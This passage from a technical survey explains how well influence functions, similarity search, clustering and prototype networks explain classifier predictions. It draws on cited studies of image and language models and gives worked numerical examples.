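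Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates often poorly matched the effect of retraining a neural network without an example. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes. A network retrained from scratch may settle on a different solution for reasons unrelated to the missing example. Researchers usually add a damping term to make $H$ invertible, which keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones. And developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.

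Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately what would happen if one adjusted the existing network to do without the example while keeping its other predictions much the same, rather than what would happen if one trained a new network without it. This estimate is useful for finding mislabelled images, but less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether deleting the tagged X-rays and training a new model would remove the fault.

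Researchers can remove some of the randomness from the comparison by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that only the data differ between the two runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks its estimates by retraining in this way and finds that their validity depends on how the developers set up the training. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. An influence score is therefore best read as a forecast of the result of a retraining experiment, which researchers can run when the answer is important enough.

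### Are similar examples usually influential?

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dogs and fish, each trained on 900 pictures of each animal. The first was a support vector machine that compared raw pixels. When it classified a test picture of a fish, the most influential training images were those closest to the test picture in pixels. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For the second classifier, they retrained only the last layer of Inception v3, a large image network. Influence on its prediction depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise the fish were of dogs. A picture of a dog can help by shifting the boundary between the two classes, but a retrieval system that shows only similar fish would never reveal that influence.

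A person also cannot tell how influential a training image is by looking at it. In another experiment, Koh and Liang altered one of the 1,800 training images so slightly that it looked unchanged, then retrained the network's last layer. For 335 of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, they found an alteration that made the network misclassify that test image.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the relation on text. They fine-tuned BERT for two tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and judging how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it. They warn that nothing guarantees that similarity reflects influence, and the rankings by similarity correlated only modestly with those by gradient methods. They then removed the 500 top-ranked training examples for each of 50 test examples, retrained the model, and recorded the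 average fall in the probability of the original answer:

| Examples removed | Sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Nearest by cosine | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Highest by influence functions | 0.53 | 0.41 |

As a group, the similar examples did affect the prediction, and on the sentiment task their effect was about as large as that of the examples selected by influence functions. Removing only 50 examples had much less effect. On the sentiment task, removing the 50 nearest by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing 50 random ones, as one would expect if many examples carry the same information. The comparison with random examples probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because a random sample contains every class, while the top-ranked examples may come mostly from one.

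### Twelve methods for language models

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) is the most extensive comparison so far. It applied twelve ways of scoring training documents to seven language models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. Four of the methods, including a form of influence functions, used gradients. Three used the model's internal states, two used embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text) from separate models, and three used the words that documents share.

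The methods largely fell into these families, and agreement between families was low. Schoenegger and Roth describe the rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores as negligible, and it was considerably lower than the modest correlation Pezeshkpour and colleagues found with BERT. The overall pattern was similar across models and tasks. When Schoenegger and Roth grouped the methods separately for each combination of model and task, the groupings had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.80 with one another, depending on the measure of agreement.

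They also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher for each output. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family. For methods from different families, it exceeded 0.65 only when they paired word overlap with embeddings from separate models. They suggest that this partial agreement explains why different methods often do equally well in practical tests.

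This test is lenient because it fits a separate weight for each output, and the weight can be negative, so two rankings count as predictable from each other even if one is the reverse of the other. This may be why influence functions and gradient similarity had high predictability but negligible correlation.

Reading the retrieved documents helped explain the disagreements. Word overlap often picked up instructions and templates that recur throughout the training data. Methods based on gradients, internal states or embeddings sometimes grouped documents by the behaviour they called for, placing refusals of unsafe requests beside statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date. Methods that disagree this much can't all be estimating the same influence well. But Schoenegger and Roth did not remove documents and retrain, so their results don't show which family of methods estimates influence most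 accurately.

### Retrieval without a causal claim: Steerling-8B

Some developers use similarity while openly giving up the claim to causation. Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs designed to be interpretable. Its technical report, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how it links a passage of output to training data:

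1. Before anyone uses the model, a separate embedding model turns each of about 11 billion chunks of training text into a list of 1,024 numbers. Guide Labs stores these in a compressed index of 808 gigabytes.
2. When Steerling-8B produces a passage, the system averages its internal representation over the passage's tokens (words or parts of words).
3. A small additional network translates this average into the embedding model's space.
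4. The system returns the nearest chunks by cosine similarity, with links to their sources.

Madsen and colleagues call the result a "scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account", and say that the Hessian calculation is intractable at this size. The disclaimer is justified, because a chunk's position in the index comes from a different model and doesn't depend on what Steerling-8B learnt from it. The system could just as readily retrieve a document that Steerling-8B had never seen, if someone added it to the index.

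The index works well as a search tool. When tested with 1,000 chunks it already contained, it returned the same chunk among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This test measures how little the compression harms the search, not whether the chunks influenced the prediction. *Prototype Language Models* describes a possible compromise called AirRep, which improves attributions by training the embeddings specifically for attributing outputs to training data.

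### Choosing a few examples to show

Even with a perfect ranking of millions of documents, we would still have to choose which ones to show, because the top ten may be near-duplicates, or unusual documents that rank highly for almost every output. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) proposes a way to score a small selection as a whole. The score measures how closely a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients, with non-negative weights, matches the gradient of the output being explained. A score of 0 decibels means the average does no better than a list of zeros, and the squared error is ten times smaller for every 10 decibels above that.

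They tested three language models of up to about one billion parameters, with 86,600 candidate examples and 1,000 outputs to explain. These are the average scores for selections of ten:

| How the ten examples were chosen | Score (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Most influential, by an approximation to influence functions | −22.87 |
| Most influential, by gradient similarity | −22.28 |
| At random | −2.57 |
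| Least influential, by either method | −0.14 |
| Most words in common with the output being explained | 22.24 |
| Word overlap, adjusted for coverage | 30.00 |

The adjusted selection picks ten of the 100 top-ranked examples, balancing high rank against how well they represent the rest. This adjustment raised the scores of the influence-based selections by only a few decibels, and they still scored far below random choice.

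The score of the least influential examples doesn't show that they make the best explanations. Schoenegger and Roth argue that removing these examples is the least likely to change the original prediction. The scoring rule may also contribute to their score. Because the weights must add up to 1, the mixture can't scale down a selection of very long gradients. A selection of very short gradients, however, gives a mixture close to zero and therefore a score close to zero decibels, which is what the least influential examples received.

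Schoenegger and Roth checked the score by training the models for one more step on each selection and measuring whether this made the original output more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation between this result and the score was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above zero. They stress that a relevant selection isn't necessarily a faithful explanation, and they can't rule out that the examples with the most words in common had little or no influence during training.

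### What similarity is still good for

Similarity can narrow the search for causes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed less than 0.0001 seconds to compute similarity scores for one test sentence, and about five minutes to compute influence functions over BERT's top five layers. An investigator can therefore retrieve a few hundred similar examples, then remove them together and retrain the model to test their joint effect. The shortlist may miss influential examples that don't resemble the input, such as the dog images that helped a model identify a fish, because agreement between families of methods is low.

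Some uses of similar examples don't require knowing whether they caused the prediction. A person checking a factual statement by Steerling-8B may only want to know whether the training data contained a reliable source for it. A developer looking for mislabelled or duplicate images can inspect the neighbours and fix any problems, whether or not those images affected the prediction.

Similar examples can also suggest which feature a model relies on. Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied cases where BERT wrongly judged that one sentence followed from another because the two shared many words. The average word overlap was 0.40 in random training pairs, 0.56 in the pairs nearest by cosine similarity in BERT's own representation, and only 0.43 in the pairs that influence functions ranked highest. It was 0.38, no higher than chance, when they measured similarity with a separate sentence model that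 they had not trained on the task. Neighbours pointed to the shortcut only when they were chosen using the classifier's own representation.

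## What does it mean to explain a prediction by its cluster?

A list of nearest neighbours explains one prediction, so checking a knee classifier on 10,000 X-rays requires 10,000 lists. Clustering reduces this work by sorting the training images into a small number of groups. A person can study each group once, then explain a new prediction by the group its X-ray belongs to: "This X-ray falls in a group of 300 training images, and 270 of them were arthritic." The algorithm groups the images by similarity, without using their labels.

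### How k-means forms groups

The most common algorithm, k-means, treats images as points in space:

1. Choose the number of clusters, *k*, and place *k* centroids (the centres of the future clusters), for example on *k* random images.
2. Assign every image to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average position of its images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no image changes cluster.

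Suppose a single number describes each of six X-rays, and the values are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12. If two centroids start at 1 and 2, one cluster gets only the X-ray at 1. The other gets the remaining five, so its centroid moves to their average, 7.6. The X-rays at 2 and 3 are now closer to the centroid at 1 and switch to it. The centroids move to 2 and 11, and no X-ray switches after that.

The aim is to make this sum small, where $x_i$ is an image and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centroid of its cluster:

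$$\sum_i \|x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\|^2$$

No step can raise the sum, but the procedure may stop at a grouping that isn't the best. Researchers therefore run it from several random starts and keep the grouping with the lowest sum. To study a network, they record the output of one layer for every training image, as in a search for neighbours, and cluster those lists of numbers instead of the raw images.

### A surrogate made of clusters

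Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, used clusters to build a surrogate model. They took a trained image network, ResNet-56, and recorded the outputs of four of its layers for the CIFAR-10 training photographs. These lists are long, with 16,384 numbers at the shallowest layer and 4,096 at the deepest, so Liu and Arık used Deep Embedded Clustering, which shortens the lists before grouping them. At each layer, the method works as follows:

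1. An autoencoder learns to compress each list to 20 numbers from which it can reconstruct the original as closely as possible.
2. The algorithm places 15 centroids among the compressed lists.
3. It then adjusts the compression and the centroids together, which pulls the images into tighter groups.

Some of the tidiness of the final groups may therefore come from step 3 rather than from the network under study.

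Membership is soft, meaning that each image belongs to every cluster to some degree, and the degrees add up to 1. If $d_k$ is the distance from the compressed image $x$ to the centroid of cluster $z_k$, then

$$p(z_k\mid x)=\frac{(1+d_k^2/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}{\sum_j (1+d_j^2/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly membership falls with distance. For an image at distances 2 and 4 from two centroids, the usual value of 1 gives memberships of 0.77 and 0.23. Liu and Arık set $\alpha$ to 100, which gives 0.996 and 0.004, so an image that is clearly closer to one centroid belongs almost entirely to that cluster.

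The surrogate then predicts the class from the memberships:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(y\mid z_k)\,p(z_k\mid x)$$

Here $p(y\mid z_k)$ is the share of class $y$ among the training images in cluster $z_k$. Liu and Arık made this calculation at each of the four layers and averaged the results. They normally weighted the layers equally, but a user can change the weights.

Take a layer with only two clusters, A and B. A new photograph has a membership of 0.7 in A, where 90% of the training images are horses, and 0.3 in B, where 20% are horses. The surrogate's probability for "horse" is

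$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.2=0.69$$

Cluster A might group pictures of horses by their shape, or it might group pictures with grassy backgrounds, if 90% of those in the training data happen to show horses. The result is 0.69 either way, because the class shares come from counting labels, regardless of what the images in the cluster have in common.

A conflict case, such as a horse on a beach, would separate the two possibilities. If the cluster is based on grass, the image's membership in it might fall to 0.1, and the surrogate's probability for "horse" would fall to 0.27. If A groups horses by shape, both numbers should stay about the same.

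### When the surrogate and the network disagree

On the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.923. Its accuracy was 0.845, compared with 0.869 for the network. Liu and Arık then trained a network on the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100, a harder collection. That network had an accuracy of 0.59, and its surrogate had an accuracy of 0.51 and a fidelity of only 0.61.

For 39% of the CIFAR-100 test photographs, the clusters supported a different answer from the network's. If the network answers "fish" and the surrogate answers "reptile", the surrogate's clusters explain a decision the network didn't make. When the two disagreed, the network was also right more often than the surrogate, since its overall accuracy was 8 percentage points higher.

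A developer could withhold the explanation in these cases, or show how strongly the clusters support the network's answer. Low support might be a useful warning, like the low credibility scores in Papernot and McDaniel's method, but Liu and Arık did not test this. When the two models agree, the explanation at least supports the network's answer, although the models may have reached it in different ways.

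Fidelity is also only meaningful on new images. On the CIFAR-10 training photographs, the surrogate matched the network every time.

### What the clusters contained

Liu and Arık inspected each cluster by looking at the training images closest to its centroid. At the shallowest of the four layers, the clusters mostly reflected colour and simple shape. One contained a cat and a frog with similar outlines and greyish-green colours. At the deepest layer, most clusters contained a single class, and some were narrower. For example, the "horse" label covers heads and whole bodies, but some clusters showed only whole horses facing one way.

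The weights on the layers change which training images the method retrieves as similar. The shallow layers favoured matching colours and the deep layers favoured matching classes, as in Dong and colleagues' search for neighbours. After looking at examples of the retrieved images, Liu and Arık considered equal weights a reasonable compromise. But they were judging what looks similar to people, and a network may well not weight its layers equally.

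The images closest to a centroid can also misrepresent the cluster. In *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars*, Davidson, Livanos and colleagues (2022) point out that good examples of a cluster are rarely near its centre. They use photographs of Jacques Chirac, who looked so different as prime minister in his forties and as president after sixty that an average of the two would represent neither well.

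Their alternative is to choose examples so that every member of the cluster lies within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of at least one of them. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more examples. Finding the smallest such set is computationally intractable in general, even for one cluster of points on a plane, so they use approximations. One approximation takes a limit on the number of examples and covers at least 63% as many images as the best possible choice would. In a cluster of arthritic knees, examples chosen this way would be more likely to include the few images without a tag, which a display of the most central images could easily leave out.

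### The number of clusters, the layer and the distance

With too few clusters, k-means can merge a small group into a larger one even if the small group is quite distinct. Suppose there are 100 X-rays at 0, 100 at 2 and 5 at 6. With two clusters, separating the five from the rest gives a sum of squared distances of 200. Separating the two large groups from each other and adding the five to the X-rays at 2 gives about 76, so this grouping is better by the k-means criterion. If the five are the conflict cases, people looking at the clusters won't see them as a group.

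Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with real images in *No Subclass Left Behind*. Standard methods often missed small clusters, which tended to be the ones the classifier did badly on, and using too many clusters produced spurious groups. They chose the number of clusters automatically with the silhouette score, which compares each image's closeness to its own cluster with its closeness to the nearest other cluster. They then split the clusters further and kept only the new groups that were well separated.

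More clusters usually raise fidelity, but they also give people more to inspect. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) recorded which cluster an image belonged to at each of several layers and called the resulting sequence, such as 2→5→1, a path. For a network that classified hair into five types, they trained a second model to predict the network's answer from the path alone. Its fidelity was 81% with five clusters at the final layer, 88% with ten and about 90% with fifteen. But going from five to fifteen clusters tripled the number of possible paths.

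In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) replaced a network's final classifier with k-means clusters formed separately within each class. Their results show that the choice of layers affects both accuracy and the detail of the explanations. On photographs of 200 bird species, the original network was 79.1% accurate, and assigning each photograph to the class of its nearest centroid gave 78.6%. Clustering small regions of each photograph, using the output of the last block of layers, gave 75.2%. Also using the two blocks before it made the explanations more detailed but lowered accuracy to 52.8%.

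A layer can also contain information that its clusters don't show. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad classes and tried to recover the narrower classes within each one. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, but cluster quality went up and down. The clusters were best at the end of ResNet-50, but in VGG-16 they were best at the first of the three final layers. The absence of a "tag" cluster is therefore weak evidence that a knee classifier ignores the tag.

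The distance measure matters too, because k-means uses squared differences. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a simple detector of factory defects that measures how far a photograph is from photographs of sound products. After a harmless change in how the software resized images, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Performance fell more with absolute differences than with squared ones, and less with fourth powers, which put more weight on the largest differences. They also found that a medical image model rated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on them, so clusters based on its representation could group patients by that text.

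Finally, k-means can form only convex clusters, so it may cut a long, curved group into pieces. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) suggests this is one reason researchers who cluster attribution maps use spectral clustering instead. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) notes that different algorithms find different groupings in a network's representations.

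### Are the clusters stable?

If the clusters change whenever someone repeats the analysis, they are a poor basis for an explanation. One can test their stability by repeating the clustering with new random starts, a different sample of images, slightly altered images or a retrained network, and comparing the results.

The adjusted Rand index is a common way to compare two clusterings. It checks whether the two clusterings agree on putting each pair of images together or apart, then corrects for chance. Suppose one clustering of four X-rays is {a, b} and {c, d}, and another is {a, b, c} and {d}. They agree on three of the six pairs, but random groupings of the same sizes would also agree on three pairs on average. The adjusted index is therefore 0, on a scale where identical clusterings score 1.

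Nguyen and Kornblith used this index to compare networks that differed only in the randomness of training. The clusters matched the true subclasses about equally well in each run, but the index was low at most layers, which means that different images were grouped together in different runs. The clustering algorithm was deterministic, so the differences must have come from the networks. A cluster can still be useful for explaining the network it came from, but a hospital that retrains its classifier would have to inspect the clusters again.

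For smaller disturbances, Kroeger and Bindschaedler measured how often the altered image stayed in the same cluster, averaged over layers. With moderate noise, 90% of the assignments and 93% of the predictions stayed the same. Shifting images by up to 5% of their width and height had more effect, leaving 81% of the assignments and 91% of the predictions unchanged. Some explanations would therefore have changed even though the predictions had not.

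*Clustering Stability*, an overview by von Luxburg (2010), describes a popular method of choosing the number of clusters that gives the most stable results. But stability is not enough for checking features, because a bright tag that looks the same on every X-ray could produce very stable clusters.

### Subgroups inside a class

Clustering the images of a single class can reveal unlabelled subgroups. Nguyen and Kornblith describe work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who clustered a network's representations of chest X-rays and found a large group with chest drains among the images of collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues had warned about such drains because doctors insert them only after the diagnosis.

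Sohoni and colleagues explain why a classifier's representation should help to find subgroups on which the classifier does badly. The final layer's only input is the representation, so if two subgroups were identically distributed in it, the classifier would do equally well on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the subgroups are at least partly separate in the representation.

One test of this approach used photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them. The network had an AUC of 0.957 overall and 0.922 on images without a patch. The clusters separated the patched and unpatched benign lesions almost perfectly. In 70% of runs, at least 77% of the lesions in one cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each other cluster. The network's AUC on lesions that had needed a biopsy was 0.875.

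The results were less clear on other tasks. In the table, precision is the share of a cluster's images that belong to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains. Every run reached at least these values:

| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
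| Men with blond hair | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Men with blond hair, separate network | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

At a precision of 0.19, ten random images from the waterbird cluster would include about two birds on land and eight on water, and someone looking at them might well notice nothing unusual. The clusters were still useful for measuring errors. Accuracy was 97.3% over all the birds, 76.8% in the worst cluster and 63.3% in the worst true subgroup, so the worst cluster revealed the problem but understated its size.

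A separate network trained on a large general collection gave much purer clusters of blond men, but the classifier's own representation worked better on the other tasks. Clusters from a separate network also describe the data rather than what the classifier has learnt. This applies to *SAGE* (2026), which clusters images using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its clusters reflected known spurious features only imperfectly. One suggested reason is that in photographs of cats and dogs, differences between the animals compete with differences between the backgrounds.

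A newer method groups images by the classifier's mistakes instead of by similarity. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) send the images that an early version of the classifier gets right to an "easy" branch, and the rest to a "hard" one. The hard branch for landbirds received 82% of the landbirds on water. Accuracy on the worst subgroup of birds was 88.0%, against 76.2% for Sohoni and colleagues' method, although the older method scored higher on two sets of handwritten digits. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to isolate a minority subgroup if its features are easy to learn, because the early classifier would make few mistakes on it.

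Subgroups are also easier to find when they have little in common. Nguyen and Kornblith got much better clusters when they built broad classes from unrelated subclasses than when the subclasses belonged together naturally. Hanawa and colleagues' subclass test merges classes at random, so a similarity measure that can tell cats from lorries within a merged class may do worse at telling tagged knees from untagged ones.

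### Tracing membership back to the input

A typical member of a cluster doesn't show which of its features put it there. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, therefore worked out how to attribute membership to parts of the input. With two clusters, the evidence that an image $x$ belongs to cluster $c$ rather than cluster $k$ is proportional to the difference between its squared distances from the two centroids:

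$$\|x-\mu_k\|^2-\|x-\mu_c\|^2$$

Suppose we describe each X-ray by two numbers, the strength of the tag and the narrowing of the joint. The centroids are at (4, 1) and (0, 2), and a new X-ray is at (3, 2). Its squared distances to them are 2 and 9, so it belongs to the cluster at (4, 1), by a margin of 7. The simplest way to explain the margin is to split it by feature. The tag contributes 3² − 1² = 8, which puts the X-ray in this cluster even though the narrowing contributes 0² − 1² = −1 and favours the other one.

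The numbers in a real representation rarely have such clear meanings. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore rewrote k-means as extra layers on top of the network, without changing any cluster assignments. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the membership score among the neurons of the layer below, roughly according to their contributions, and repeats this for each layer down to the pixels. For a handwritten 3, the method highlighted two empty areas on the left. Filling them in would have turned the 3 into an 8.

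They also applied it to clusters from the image network VGG-16. At a middle layer, the clusters responded to colours, edges at particular angles, and textures such as sky. At the last layer they studied, separate clusters responded to a tram, to traffic signs and to a small street light.

These clusters grouped positions within an image rather than whole images, so a tag and a joint can fall into different clusters. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) similarly uses k-means on the representations of small patches from all the training images, and treats the centroids as recurring patterns. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compares repeated splitting by k-means with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation into many features, with only a few active at once. For grasshoppers, the one class it illustrates, the k-means groups were easier to label as antennae, eyes or body.

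A map of this kind explains why an image belongs to a cluster, which isn't the same as why the classifier chose its answer. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) ranks pairs of clusters, one from an early block of VGG-16 and one from a late block, by their joint relevance. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the two highest-ranked pairs focused on its body, and the next three on the grass behind it and the edge of a net.

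### Auditing a classifier with cluster paths

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether their paths could expose a shortcut that they had planted. They added coloured patches to photographs so that 90% of the cats had a red patch and 90% of the dogs had a blue one, with other colours among the rest. A network trained on these photographs had an accuracy of 96.5%, which fell to 54% when they made the colours random. They clustered its representations at four layers, and nearly all of the 10,000 photographs followed one of three paths:

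| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | mixed colours |

The large numbers in the table are weak evidence of what the network learnt, since a network that recognised the animals properly would also put most blue-patched dogs on one path. The 52 cats on the "dog" path are more informative, because at least 50 of them had a blue patch, so the network grouped those cats by colour rather than by animal. Cats and dogs without a red or blue patch ended up together on the third path in almost equal numbers, which also suggests that the network relied on the patches to separate them.

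Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew which colours to count when the answer was planted, but their study of hair had no planted answer. One path for "blond" mostly contained women against warm, earthy backgrounds, including some with brown hair whom the network had misclassified. Kroeger and Bindschaedler thought the background and the person's gender had probably caused the errors. They did not change the backgrounds to check, and they describe the method as finding statistical correlations rather than causes.

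The amount of material to inspect also grows quickly. One experiment on a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, used 20 clusters at each of three layers and 100 at the last. Of the 800,000 possible paths through these clusters, 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the photographs, but a rare conflict case would probably be among the other 27,712.

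## Does it help to build the classifier out of examples?

A nearest-neighbour search or a cluster-based surrogate runs alongside the classifier, so its answer can differ from the prediction it is meant to explain. A prototype network avoids this by storing examples, or parts of examples, as prototypes and computing its prediction from the input's similarity to them. The similar examples given as an explanation are therefore the ones used to compute the prediction.

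Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) made this case in *This Looks Like That* for ProtoPNet, the design that most later prototype networks build on. They compare it to a radiologist who checks a suspected tumour against typical images of tumours. They argue that explanations fitted to a finished network don't show how it decides, whereas ProtoPNet uses its explanations to classify. Its prototypes are small parts of training photographs, so it can match a bird's head to one photograph and the wing to another.

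### How ProtoPNet reaches an answer

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species. It classifies a photograph as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each list represents a patch of the photograph.
2. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance between every patch and every prototype, which is a list of the same length.
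3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, which is high when the distance is small.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score among the 49 positions.
5. For each class, it multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by that class's weights and adds them up. The class with the highest total is the answer.

If $z$ is a patch, $p_j$ a prototype and $w_{kj}$ the weight that connects prototype $j$ to class $k$, then

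$$s_j=\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon} \qquad\quad \text{total}_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,s_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when a patch and a prototype coincide.

Take a knee classifier with only four positions and three prototypes, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.0001. The table gives the squared distances for one X-ray:

| Prototype | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Highest similarity |
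|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint (arthritis) | 4 | 1 | **0.25** | 4 | 1.6 |
| Hospital tag (arthritis) | 4 | **0.01** | 1 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Wide joint (no arthritis) | 4 | 4 | **1** | 4 | 0.7 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the totals are 6.2 for "arthritis" and 0.7 for "no arthritis", which gives a probability of 99.6% for arthritis. The tag contributes about three quarters of the arthritis total, and a doctor who saw the three prototypes with their scores would notice the fault at once. A list of neighbours doesn't show exactly how much each example contributed to the prediction.

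The prototypes start as lists of numbers that training can adjust freely. Two extra terms in the loss pull each training image towards at least one prototype of its own class and push it away from the prototypes of other classes. In a step called projection, ProtoPNet then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that people can see the prototype as a picture. Chen and colleagues proved that projection can't change a correct and sufficiently confident prediction if it moves the prototypes only a little. Finally, they adjust the weights between prototypes and classes, pushing those that link a prototype to classes other than its own towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "not a sparrow, therefore a finch".

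Classifiers built this way lose little accuracy. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard networks and compared each with the same network without prototypes. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the six ProtoPNets were more accurate than their counterparts.

### Similarity to a network and to a person

Anyone can check the addition in step 5, but the distances in step 2 depend on the lists of numbers from step 1, which come from an ordinary neural network that is no easier to understand than any other. The explanation therefore makes sense to a person only if the patches that are close together for the network are the same ones that look alike to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the network can place patches that look alike far apart and patches that look different close together.

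In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph of a bird and a prototype, such as a head, that the network had matched sensibly. They then computed a change to the pixels, too small for people to see, that would move the match elsewhere. In one photograph, the network matched the prototype of a head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score than it had given the real head. The predicted species stayed the same. On 200 test photographs, the method could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93% for another. Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced these figures to 34% and 27%, but also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

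That experiment requires someone to attack the network on purpose, and ordinary networks are vulnerable to similar attacks. The second experiment is more worrying because the same problem could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and left the rest unchanged. People can barely see the difference, and a dataset assembled from several sources could easily contain it.

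The three ProtoPNets they trained were 80–82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% accurate on the originals. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the species whose training photographs were compressed must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learnt to use the compression as a shortcut, but their explanations didn't reveal this. They displayed bird parts that matched the prototypes well when a photograph was compressed, yet the similarity scores dropped sharply for the original of the same photograph.

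A hospital tag occupies one corner of an X-ray, so it could appear as a prototype of its own, as in the example above. But compression affects every patch of a photograph, so no prototype would show it separately. Hoffmann and colleagues largely removed the problem by compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, which gave accuracies of 75–78% on both sets of test photographs. However, someone would have to suspect compression already to think of this remedy. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

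The display can also show the match in the wrong place. ProtoPNet enlarges its grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, point out that this assumes each position in the grid still corresponds to the same place in the photograph after many layers of processing. They instead traced the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels.

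### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how much the pictures attached to prototypes matter. They used ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network that divides an image into patches and processes them with a vision transformer. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four patches. The similarity score is the sum of their cosine similarities, so it can be at most 4. Baniecki and Biecek altered the network in three steps:

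1. They trained it on the 200 bird species in the normal way.
2. For each prototype, they searched a collection of car photographs for the patches whose representations were most similar to it, and put those in its place.
3. They trained the network a little further so that its final weights fitted the new prototypes.

They also tried replacing the prototypes with patches from photographs of 13 bird species that were not among the 200. These are the average accuracies over five runs for three versions of the transformer:

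| Transformer | Original prototypes | Other birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Baniecki and Biecek illustrate the result with a DeiT-Small network that reached 85%, slightly above the average for its type. It correctly identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight (a score of 3.23 out of 4). It recognised lazuli buntings, which are blue, by their similarity to blue parts of cars.

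The altered network still recognises birds using what it learnt from bird photographs. Step 2 picks the car patches closest to each old prototype, so the network still measures distances from nearly the same points. Further training corrects for the small shift. When Baniecki and Biecek used car patches without this matching, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower on average.

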